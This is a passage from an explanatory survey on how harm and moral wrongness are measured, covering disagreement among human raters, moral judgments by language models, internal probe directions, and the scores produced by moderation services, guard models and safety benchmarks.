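None of this tests whether there is one true severity. Mishra and colleagues assume there is, as is usual in item response theory. They add that if severity has several dimensions, researchers can apply the measures to each one if raters score them separately. They also describe true severity as influencing every rater monotonically. That allows for A and B but not for C, whose perception function would have to run backward. If C's scores did appear in the data, the measures would be low, but they couldn't show whether C perceives severity poorly or is accurately perceiving something else.

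The results for Black raters are some evidence against a single scale of severity. If the guidelines and the crowd were both imperfect indicators of the same property, switching from one to the other shouldn't greatly change which groups' ratings follow it most closely. The measures also don't cleanly isolate thresholds. In a simulation where raters lowered some of their higher scores, weighted recall area fell substantially while monotonic precision area hardly changed.

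### A shared ranking with disputed labels

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) tested how chatbots treat disabled people. Four raters, chosen for their experience of disability and their expertise, judged 175 prompts in twelve categories of harm. The prompts range from a question about how a blind person can cook an egg to a request for reasons people with visual impairments shouldn't vote.

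The raters' median harm scores ranged from 2 to 4 out of 5, but the raters ranked the categories almost identically (rank correlation 0.99). They agreed only moderately on three severity scales, which covered urgency, legal consequences and harm to the person (alpha between 0.43 and 0.56). Kim and colleagues kept these scales separate because dangerous physical advice may have no legal consequences, and denying someone the vote may pose no immediate physical danger.

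Raters seem to rank the categories in the same order but set different thresholds. They may not agree as closely on individual prompts, because each category's score is an average over at least ten prompts, and disagreements about single prompts could cancel out, as they do in crime surveys. Kim and colleagues also report that each rater's highest-rated categories matched that person's own disability, which is hard to reconcile with nearly identical rankings unless the top categories had very close scores.

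Pairs of raters also labeled 525 chatbot responses as harmful or safe. Their agreement was weak, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Different thresholds can produce a kappa this low without any disagreement about order. Suppose one person flags the worst 10 percent of responses and another flags the worst 40 percent. They agree on 70 percent of responses, and chance alone would give 58 percent, so

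$$\kappa=\frac{0.70-0.58}{1-0.58}\approx0.29.$$

This doesn't show that thresholds explain the result in *DisaBench*. The near-perfect ranking was of prompts, but the labels were for responses, and a prompt's severity explained only about 1 percent of the variation in whether the response was harmful. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, and lowest for pity (0.09) and for erasure (0.18), which means ignoring a disability when it matters. Kim and colleagues think disabled people disagree about the norms in these two categories, because the same instructions worked well in other categories. People who disagree about whether pity is harmful at all probably rank a pitying response differently, so their rankings may differ as well as their thresholds.

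A fifth rater settled the 143 disputed responses, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe. This person had experience finding failures in AI systems but had not lived with a disability, and flagged fewer of the subtle harms. The final harm rate was 23.6 percent, but it could have been from 13 to 40 percent, depending on the fifth rater's decisions.

### When one expert's 4 is another's 2

Experts also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages. After a 90-minute session practicing the scales together, they scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Single-rater reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor.

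The lowest figure was for boundaries, meaning how clearly a response stated the limits of what an AI can do. The strictest psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of all 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that the most lenient psychiatrist scored as a 4 (96 percent) and 89 percent of the rest. Knowing the lenient psychiatrist's score therefore helps very little in predicting the strict one's, and the strict one's scores vary so little that there is hardly any ranking to compare. A simple correction for a two-point difference in threshold would not remove this disagreement.

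The psychiatrists appear to have applied very different thresholds when scoring responses for boundaries, with no sign that they ranked the responses in opposite orders. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others scored it low. But a large difference in strictness can make alpha negative on its own. Their other measure of reliability was 0.087, and it can be positive only if the psychiatrists' scores tended on average to rise and fall together, at least slightly.

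The interviews suggest that the psychiatrists also used different criteria. The strict one gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The strict psychiatrist would probably prefer a response with the reminder but no referral to one with a referral but no reminder, and the lenient psychiatrist would probably prefer the reverse. They could therefore rank responses differently, but the strict psychiatrist used too little of the scale for the ratings to confirm this.

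The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicide or self-harm, and least about responses on ADHD. In crime surveys, by contrast, people tend to agree most about extreme cases. But the psychiatrists were rating how well an AI had responded, not how dangerous suicide is, and they disagreed about how directive the AI should be.

Jafari and colleagues object that averaging a 4 and a 2 produces a 3, which reflects neither expert's judgment. But if two raters rank the responses in the same order, averaging keeps that order, even when it produces scores neither gave. The objection is much stronger if the psychiatrists would rank responses differently. No psychiatrist rated the same response twice, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement was noise, and three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent the whole profession.

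### Error or information

Some researchers treat disagreement as error and try to reduce it with better instructions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call this the prescriptive approach, in which raters apply written rules and set their own opinions aside. In the descriptive approach, raters give their own opinions, as in a survey.

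Röttger and colleagues compared the approaches by having three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition didn't help, so raters seem to need detailed rules before they stop relying on their own views. This is a strong argument for the prescriptive approach when a company already has a content policy. If raters then disagree, either someone has misapplied the rules or the rules are unclear, and the company can fix either problem. Written rules also let outsiders see and challenge the standard. However, a high kappa shows that the labels are reliable without showing that they measure wrongness.

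Other researchers treat disagreement as information, because a majority vote can erase a view that a minority holds consistently. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for recovering such views from people's labels. The method lists the concepts in each text, such as a weapon or a false claim, then finds simple rules that predict when a particular person calls a text unsafe.

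In one test, a language model was instructed to label texts once as "Alice," who considers weapons safe, and once as "Bob," who considers drugs safe. The method recovered this difference. Alice and Bob would rank a text about guns and a text about drugs in opposite orders, so neither is simply stricter than the other.

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to a dataset in which 123 people judged the same 350 chatbot conversations. Some raters misunderstood the task and called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although they were told to judge only the chatbot's response. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, a case the instructions didn't clearly cover. Raters also differed by age. When a user insisted that the Earth is flat and the chatbot replied kindly and then asked about Mount Everest, Millennials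 considered the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The method had only 350 conversations to learn from, so some of the rules it found may be due to chance.

These examples show why neither approach is right for all disagreement. If people misread the task, preserving their labels would only preserve mistakes, and better instructions would help. Better instructions could also settle how to rate a chatbot that changes the subject, but that means choosing between two reasonable standards. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have made their psychiatrists agree, because the psychiatrists disagreed about what an AI should do, not about what the instructions meant. A rule that a chatbot must identify itself as an AI to score above 2 would probably have raised agreement on boundaries considerably, but it would have done so by adopting the strict psychiatrist's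 standard.

Researchers have proposed ways to preserve disagreement among raters. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their approach before they start, so that each rating comes with the standard behind it, and that systems send the most disputed cases to a person. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that a classifier also flags what those groups consider harmful. However, the added rules can only make a text count as unsafe, so a group that thinks the majority flags too much would have no way to reduce the number of texts flagged.

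## Moral ratings by language models and the structure behind them

Language models can do the rating instead of people. Nine models put hateful comments in much the same order as human raters did, but moral acceptability covers many more kinds of act. Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues first described in 2021, was an early system for this wider task. It gives a short verdict on a situation that a user types in. For example, it labels killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

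Delphi was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgments, mostly from educated white Americans who do paid online tasks. On examples left out of its training, it matched the raters' labels 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 79.5 percent for GPT-4. But its verdicts don't fall on one scale. It labels throwing a metal ball "dangerous" and throwing a meatball "rude," so anyone who wanted a score would have to decide which is worse.

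Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that the training data mix morality with other things. Delphi called it bad to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral. It also returned "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee as a Mormon and for drinking coffee while pregnant, although the first answer reflects a religious rule and the second a medical concern. A score learned from such verdicts would measure something like general disapproval.

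Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that its verdicts only reflect what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that any system's verdicts on new acts are claims about what people ought to do. They add that average opinion cannot replace ethics, because people work out their moral views through argument and dissent.

In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi has pervasive biases and little awareness of other cultures, and they publish its judgments without endorsing them. They compare Delphi to a procedure the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, which looks for patterns in many people's judgments. Rawls later added principles of justice to correct shared prejudices, and Jiang and colleagues say Delphi completes only the first half of this method. They defend the broad training data by citing psychologists who find no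 coherent distinction between moral rules and social conventions. This defense is reasonable for "rude" but doesn't cover the soy milk example.

### Contested cases

A model can match most labels by getting the easy cases right. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied harder cases in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, along with 51,776 verdicts from other users. They had a model reword the posts so that the tested models couldn't just recall the forum's answers. They then asked each of ten models about each dilemma as many times as it had human verdicts, and compared the model's share of "acceptable" answers with the human share. On average, the best single model, OpenAI's o1, was off by 23 percentage points, and a panel of all ten was off by 22.

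The models came close to matching the share of people who gave each answer when more than 90 percent of people agreed, but the GPT models were off by about 34 percentage points on dilemmas where people were almost evenly split. Even the best models often kept giving the same answer to these dilemmas, usually "acceptable."

This pattern partly follows from how the comparison works. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would still be off by 5 points when 95 percent of people agree and by 45 points when 55 percent agree. Asking one model the same question many times measures how much its answers vary, not how much it estimates people disagree. Still, anyone who replaced a panel of people with repeated ratings from one model would lose most of the panel's disagreement.

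The models' explanations also covered a narrower range of values than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in both sets of explanations into 60 groups. The ten most common groups in each set accounted for 81.6 percent of mentions in the models' explanations but only 35.2 percent in people's. Nine of the ten groups were the same in both sets. Autonomy alone made up 22.3 percent of mentions in the models' explanations, compared with 5.5 percent in people's.

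Russo and colleagues then told the models which values to apply, drawing them at random from those that people mention for each topic. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most contested dilemmas. The particular values seem to matter, because instructions based on the six broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory didn't help. If random instructions of any sort could narrow the gap by making answers more varied when opinion is split, these would probably have helped too. This suggests that people disagree about such dilemmas at least partly because they weigh different values, and not only because some are stricter than others.

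### The same verdict on different grounds

People and models may reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 short cases selected from ETHICS, a public set of moral questions. Three people and seven models judged each case and, for three of the five types of question, chose their reasons from a fixed list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority's verdict in 88 to 89 percent of cases.

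Agreement on reasons was much lower. When judges could choose several moral principles, Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one chose. If one judge picks harm and disrespect and the other picks harm and dishonesty, the overlap is one third.

| Agreement on reasons | Between people | Between people and models |
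|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday acts | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Principles, excuses for not doing a duty | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Main fault or merit of an excuse | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Reasons about what people deserve | 0.73 | 0.65 |

People hardly agreed with one another on principles either, so the contrast between 89 percent and 0.24 makes the models look more unusual than they are. Two judges are also much more likely to agree by chance on a yes-or-no verdict than on a selection from ten principles.

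The stronger evidence is that the models' reasons differed from people's in a consistent direction. In one case, someone says they don't have to pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. All the people and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three people labeled it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models labeled it morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often, at 37.9 percent, while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time. Those models also cited broken promises much less often than people did.

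Such differences could matter in new cases. If the driver had borrowed the car instead of stealing it, the excuse would be just as irrelevant but would involve nothing morally wrong. A judge who had objected to the theft might then give a different verdict. However, the reasons that models and people list may not be what produced their verdicts. The five participants also shared a broadly Central European background.

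### Sensitivity to wording

A rating of an act should stay the same when only irrelevant details change. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added an emotion to 4,678 descriptions of contested acts. In one description, the narrator buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting from a shelter, feeling joy in one version and remorse in another. Seven models rated each version from 1 (a clear violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable).

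The researchers also used groups of four nearly identical claims about what someone deserves, two reasonable and two unreasonable. The table gives results for four of the models. The last column shows how often the added emotion made the unreasonable claims score higher than the reasonable ones.

| Model | Average change, positive emotion | Average change, negative emotion | Groups reversed (positive / negative) |
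|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |

The reversals are a more serious problem than the average changes. All four claims in a group received the same emotion, so lowering every rating by a point would not have changed their order. The effect must have differed between nearly identical claims, and adjusting a model's threshold would not fix that. Individual ratings can also change by more than the average. With a positive emotion, GPT-5.1's ratings rose by only 0.12 points on average, but the standard deviation of the changes was 0.82.

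Some of these changes may be reasonable. One of the templates begins "Out of [emotion]," which supplies a motive, and acting out of anger may be worse than acting out of compassion. The models rated acts as more acceptable when the emotion was remorse, which can also soften people's judgments of blame. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show the same systematic shifts, but they asked only four people to rate 100 of the acts. With a negative emotion, one person's average rating fell by 0.26 points and another's rose by 0.85.

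Questionnaires designed for people have similar problems. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The morality test was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has items such as "It can never be right to kill a human being." Most models were about as consistent as people when the researchers rephrased the items. But many changed their answers when they listed the options in reverse, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree." A model that tends to pick the last option would strongly agree in one version and strongly disagree in the other.

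The scores also predicted the models' behavior poorly. For morality, Jung and colleagues asked the models for advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work, and checked which values the advice supported. Across the three tests, correlations between scores and behavior were negative or only weakly positive. Yet the tests correlated with one another as they do in people. For example, the correlation between sexism and racism scores was 0.47. Scores on different tests can therefore correlate as theory predicts even when they are a poor guide to behavior.

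### Directions inside a model

Researchers can also look for a scale of wrongness in a model's internal activity. When a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. A probe direction is a set of weights, one for each number, and the weighted sum of the numbers gives the text a score that tracks a concept. For example, if the list had two numbers and the weights were 0.6 and 0.8, a text represented as (3, 1) would score 2.6 and one represented as (1, 3) would score 3.0. Researchers can find the weights by training a simple classifier to separate two sets of texts, or by subtracting the average activity for one set from the average for the other. Some safety systems use such probes to detect harmful requests.

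The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. If all moral concepts shared one direction, that would be some evidence for a general scale.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained separate probes for harm, cheating, oppression, betrayal, subversion of authority and degradation. The training data for each probe was 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral but otherwise similar. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, the average cosine similarity between the six probes' directions was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six unrelated concepts, including tense, topic and sentiment. Results for the moral directions were similar in two other OLMo models.

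To see what 0.26 means, suppose each direction $d_i$ combines a shared direction $s$ with a part $u_i$ of its own, where $s$ and all the $u_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another:

$$d_i=g\,s+\sqrt{1-g^2}\,u_i,\qquad \cos(d_i,d_j)=g^2.$$

Then $g$ is about 0.51, and the shared part accounts for 26 percent of each direction's squared length. The other 74 percent is specific to that direction's kind of wrong, so the model's six moral directions are related but distinct.

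It isn't clear what the shared part represents. The probes learned to tell moral sentences from neutral ones, so the shared part may reflect whether a text is about morality, in which case a white lie and a murder could get the same score. It may also reflect emotion, since moral sentences tend to be emotional. Reblitz-Richardson raised this possibility but didn't test it. Saim and Jiang showed that emotional wording can change moral ratings, which makes it more of a concern.

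The directions also depend on the texts used to find them. Reblitz-Richardson re-estimated them in a larger model from 30 vignettes written by psychologists. The cosine between the old and new directions for the *same* kind of wrong was only 0.07 to 0.21. By comparison, directions for *different* kinds of wrong in the original data had an average cosine of 0.41 with the same method, though at another layer of the model. Much of the mismatch could be noise, since there were only five vignettes for each kind, but some of what the probes found may be the style of a dataset.

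When Reblitz-Richardson applied the original probes to narrative moral dilemmas, the probes scored the moral text above its neutral partner in more than 95 percent of pairs. But the scores had shifted with the style of writing, so the cut-offs learned from the short sentences often failed, and for loyalty and authority they did little better than chance.

### Separate directions and pluralism

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found separate directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and argue that this supports pluralist theories of morality over theories based on harm alone.

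The directions carry information about moral content. Yu and colleagues tested them on Reddit posts that people had labeled by type of moral concern. In all seven models without chat training, each direction separated the relevant posts from a comparison set, though the weakest did so only modestly. Adding a direction to a model's activity also changed its answers to a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the score rose or fell roughly in proportion to the amount added. However, Jung and colleagues' results cast doubt on how well questionnaire answers predict a model's other behavior.

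The method behind the argument for pluralism can remove the wrongness that different moral violations share. To find the direction for care, for example, Yu and colleagues took the average activity for violations of care and subtracted the average for other moral violations or for breaches of social convention. Suppose the average activity has three parts, for wrongness, cruelty and cheating. If it is (5, 3, 0) for cruel acts and (5, 0, 3) for cheating, the difference is (0, 3, −3). Both kinds of act are strongly wrong, but the wrongness cancels because it is equal. Subtracting breaches of convention could leave some of it, but would still remove whatever such breaches share with moral wrongs. Reblitz-Richardson subtracted neutral sentences instead and found a shared component.

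A model could also have separate directions for different kinds of wrong and still represent wrongness on one scale, just as it can have separate directions for trucks and bicycles and represent the weight of both in the same way. Someone who believes that all wrongs are harms can still tell a betrayal from a theft. A better test would be to find a direction that tracks the wrongness of different betrayals, then check whether it also tracks the wrongness of different thefts. Brain-imaging researchers ran this kind of test by using ratings of one type of violation to predict ratings of another.

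### Moral value in other ratings

A direction that tracks moral value may also affect judgments unrelated to morality. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs, and made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. The correlation between moral and grammar ratings was 0.05 for people and 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water.

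Many open models showed this effect, but the closed ones didn't. The effect was more widespread in ratings of economic value. Cho and colleagues added an object with a known price, such as a watch, to each of the 17 sentences. GPT-5.4 nano's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.61 with the logarithm of the price and at 0.46 with how moral people considered the act. For Qwen2.5 7B, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.73. The models had to rate whole sentences, so some may have taken the question to include the value of the act. Cho and colleagues compared these ratings with shop prices, not with people's answers to the same question, so it is unclear how far people would have made the same mistake.

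Cho and colleagues also reversed the part of the activity along the moral direction in three open models, which made the models' ratings of grammar and price more accurate. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation with price rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. So the direction influences more than moral judgments, and may partly represent goodness in general. The researchers suggest that models learn to connect different kinds of value because people use the word "good" for all of them.

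The effect went almost entirely one way. Bad grammar and high prices had little influence on the models' moral ratings, which correlated with people's at 0.91 to 0.99. This agreement is reassuring for those 17 acts, but it isn't evidence that the ratings measure a single property.

### What a high correlation leaves open

The invented ratings below run from 0 (not wrong at all) to 10 (extremely wrong).

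| Act | People's average | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Returning a lost wallet | 0 | 0 |
| Giving blood | 0 | 0 |
| Reading a partner's messages | 4 | 6 |
| Lying on a résumé | 5 | 5 |
| Mocking a colleague's accent | 6 | 4 |
| Poisoning a relative | 10 | 10 |
| Torturing a prisoner | 10 | 10 |

The model's ratings have a correlation of 0.96 with people's average ratings, although the model ranks the three middle acts in the opposite order. Those three hardly affect the correlation because the four extreme acts contribute so much to it. A system that blocks anything the model rates above 5.5 would stop the snooping and allow the mockery, whereas a system using people's averages would do the reverse.

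A score can correlate well with wrongness while measuring something else. Suppose a table of prison sentences gives 20 years for the poisoning and the torture and zero for the other five acts. It correlates at 0.83 with people's average ratings, but it doesn't distinguish mocking a colleague from giving blood. Emotional intensity, legal risk and harm all tend to be high for atrocities and low for kind acts, so a model could base its ratings on any mixture of them and still correlate well with people's ratings on such a list.

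Cho and colleagues' experiment covered a similarly wide range of acts. Each act appeared in four versions, so the 68 sentences described only 17 different acts on which people and models could disagree.

The correlation between a model's moral ratings and people's is more informative when researchers leave out the extreme acts and calculate it separately for each type of wrong. It will probably fall even for a good model, as the correlation between groups of people does when a crime survey covers only one type of crime. A fair test therefore compares the model with a second panel of people who rate the same acts. If two panels correlate at 0.6 on contested acts and the model correlates with each of them at 0.6, the model is doing about as well as another panel would. If the model's correlation is only 0.2, its high correlation on the full list came mostly from acts that are easy to judge.

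## The scores that safety classifiers and benchmarks give, compared

A developer who wants to filter a chatbot's messages can use a ready-made moderation service or guard model, and the companies that make them publish what their scores mean. The table covers four services and one guard model. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes the filters for Google's Gemini models. The guard model is Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026 for anyone to download. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

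| Product | Range | What the company says the number means | Separate categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 to 1 | How confident the model is that the content belongs in the category | 13 |
| Microsoft | 0 to 7 | How severe the consequences of showing the content would be | 4 |
| AWS | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.2 | How strongly the content matches the category's definition | 5 |
| Google Cloud | Two scores, each 0 to 1 | The probability of harm, and its severity | 4 |
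| Shieldstral | 0 to 1 | The probability of "yes" rather than "no" to a question the user writes | One question at a time |

None of these companies presents its number as a measure of wrongness. AWS and Microsoft both call theirs a severity score but mean different things by it. A mild but unmistakable insult could match AWS's definition of an insult perfectly and score 1. The same insult would be near the bottom of Microsoft's scale, where "I hate you" is an example of level 2.

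Microsoft defines severity the same way for all four of its categories, so showing a text at level 5 for violence should be about as bad as showing one at level 5 for sexual content. But its level 5 example for violence is advice on killing a stranger, and its level 5 example for sexual content is a one-sentence account of consensual sex. Few people would consider these equally harmful to publish. The levels seem at most to rank texts within each category, and a site that uses the same cut-off for all four is making its own judgment about how the categories compare.

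Google Cloud reports separate scores for probability and severity because the two can differ. In its example of a blocked response, the probability of dangerous content is 0.95 and the severity is 0.43. Google's *Safety settings* compares the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first may be more likely to count as unsafe, although the second describes something worse. The filters described in *Safety settings* block on probability alone, while Google Cloud's programming interface by default blocks a response if either score reaches the chosen level. The verbal labels don't put the two scores on a common scale, since in Google Cloud's examples a probability of 0.72 and a severity of 0.31 both count as "medium."

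OpenAI's confidence scores aren't necessarily probabilities. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes an earlier version of the documentation that warned against reading them that way. The current guide doesn't include that warning, but OpenAI tells developers that policies based on the scores may need recalibration as the model changes. A score of 0 can also be misleading, because the model checks for harassment only in text. According to the guide, an image sent alone gets 0 for harassment whatever it shows.

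The 13 scores also differ in accuracy. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports a measure of how well each score separates content in its category from other content, where 1 is perfect. It ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Rare categories tend to get lower figures on this measure, so part of the gap may be due to rarity rather than the model. A developer who uses 0.5 as the cut-off for every category will probably get different error rates in each.

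### A score from one word

Shieldstral's score comes from a single word. The user writes a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the model works out how likely it would be to answer "yes" or "no":

$$s=\frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.3, "no" has 0.2 and other words share the rest, the score is 0.6. The standard cut-off is 0.5.

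Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) calls this a "calibrated yes/no probability." But Calvi and colleagues' benchmark results are mostly F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that were correct with the share of unsafe items the model caught. F1 measures decisions at one cut-off, so it can't show whether the model's probabilities are calibrated. Calvi and colleagues also repeated rule-breaking examples in the training data because there were fewer of them. Scores calibrated to that mixture would be too high on a site where violations are rare, as with Perspective's scores.

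Users can also tell Shieldstral to be strict or lenient. This can change the score while the cut-off stays at 0.5, so a 0.6 under strict instructions does not mean the same thing as a 0.6 under lenient ones.

The same cut-off can also suit one model and not another. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* compares Shieldstral with ShieldGemma, an older guard model, using a cut-off of 0.5 for both. On prompts from HarmBench, ShieldGemma's F1 was 50 percent and Shieldstral's was 99. If all those prompts are harmful, an F1 of 50 percent means ShieldGemma scored only about a third of them above 0.5. It may still have ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, even if it scored most of the harmful ones below 0.5, because F1 at a fixed cut-off doesn't measure ranking.

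Most guard models don't return a score. Of the 11 that Calvi and colleagues list, eight give only a label, in some cases with reasons. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with a middle label, "controversial," which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. In one set of 11 comparisons, switching from strict to loose lowered the F1 of a mid-sized version by 13 to 44 points. The published averages use whichever mode did better on each benchmark, but a site can't tell which mode is better for its own content without labeled examples.

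Some software puts these different kinds of scores on one scale. A library from Mozilla.ai offers several moderation services through one interface. According to its page *Azure Content Safety*, the library divides Microsoft's severity level by 7, so level 4 becomes 0.57. In a thread on Microsoft's forum, *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, someone says that no direct conversion exists between OpenAI's scores and Microsoft's levels, but suggests a rough one.

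### Five benchmarks, taken apart

Safety benchmarks use automated scores to compare AI models. A benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, usually another language model with written instructions, which labels each answer as safe or unsafe. The share of answers labeled unsafe is the tested model's unsafe rate. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much this rate depends on the prompts and how much on the scorer.

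They took five benchmarks whose lists of harms all come from AI companies' usage policies, and paired each set of prompts with each scorer, for 25 combinations. They tested 13 open models: four standard chat models, three that developers had altered to stop them refusing, and six with further training, some of it in finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once and all five scorers judged the same answers, so differences between the scorers' results couldn't come from differences in the answers. The table gives the results for prompts from one of the benchmarks, ForbiddenQuestions.

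| Scorer | What counts as unsafe | Unsafe rate, same answers |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Almost any answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | An answer that is specific and convincing | about 45% |
| HarmEval | An answer that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of harmful compliance | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | An answer with specific harmful details | about 12% |

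Two companies could therefore report unsafe rates of 12 and 97 percent for models that gave identical answers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of comparisons between models because it labeled nearly everything unsafe.

Changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the set of prompts did. The median standard deviation of the rate was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across sets of prompts. As an example of spreads this size, rates of 10, 20, 40 and 50 percent have a standard deviation of about 0.16, and rates of 20, 20, 40 and 40 percent have a standard deviation of 0.10.

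Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this result suggestive, which seems right. The scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, and a fair coin would give eight or more heads in 13 tosses 29 percent of the time. A test that also accounts for the size of the differences gave a p-value of 0.05. The result also depends on the benchmarks they chose. The prompts in these five come from similar sources, but the definitions of "unsafe" differ widely, so benchmarks with more varied prompts might give the opposite result.

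JailbreakBench's results varied least from one set of prompts to another (0.056), and StrongREJECT's varied most (0.142). Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute steadier results to strict thresholds and explicit instructions. But JailbreakBench's scorer flags few answers, which leaves its rates little room to vary, just as the rates of a scorer that called every answer safe would not vary at all.

The scorers disagreed most on HarmEval's prompts, which its developers had selected using a Perspective score cut-off of 0.7. Khan and Hadfield-Menell think this favored prompts with toxic wording over prompts where it is clear what an unsafe answer would be.

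Scorers that differed only in their thresholds would usually rank the models in the same order. These scorers mostly agreed at the extremes. Gemma, the safest model, always ranked between 11th and 13th, where 13th is safest, and two of the altered models were always among the four least safe. The scorers agreed less in the middle, where one finance model's rank varied by nine places, and the ranks of another finance model and a medical model each varied by six. Some of this variation may be noise, because a few answers can change the order of models with nearly equal unsafe rates. But a buyer choosing between two ordinary models is likely to be comparing models in the middle.

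### The same harm on different benchmarks

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also checked whether benchmarks agree about particular harms, using the multitrait-multimethod test that Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by how often they help with fraud. If that ranking measures something about fraud, it should resemble another benchmark's fraud ranking more than it resembles the first benchmark's malware ranking. If it doesn't, the ranking may depend more on the benchmark's prompts and scorer than on the kind of harm.

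The table shows the average rank correlations for ten harms. A harm passes if the first number is higher than the second.

| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
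| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The first four harms pass, but by at most 0.029. With only 13 models, a single correlation of 0.84 has a 95 percent range of roughly 0.54 to 0.95. These numbers are somewhat more precise because they average several correlations, but differences this small still mean very little. The clear divide is between the first seven harms and the last three.

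The two columns are nearly equal for the first seven. We would expect this if the models differed mainly in one general tendency to refuse, because any two rankings would then be about equally similar. Such a tendency would support ranking models by an overall safety score, at least on these harms, but the near-equal columns are poor evidence that a benchmark's fraud score measures anything specific to fraud. The altered models probably strengthen the pattern, since they comply with almost everything. The tendency to refuse is also a property of the models, so it can't show that fraud and malware lie on one scale of wrongness.

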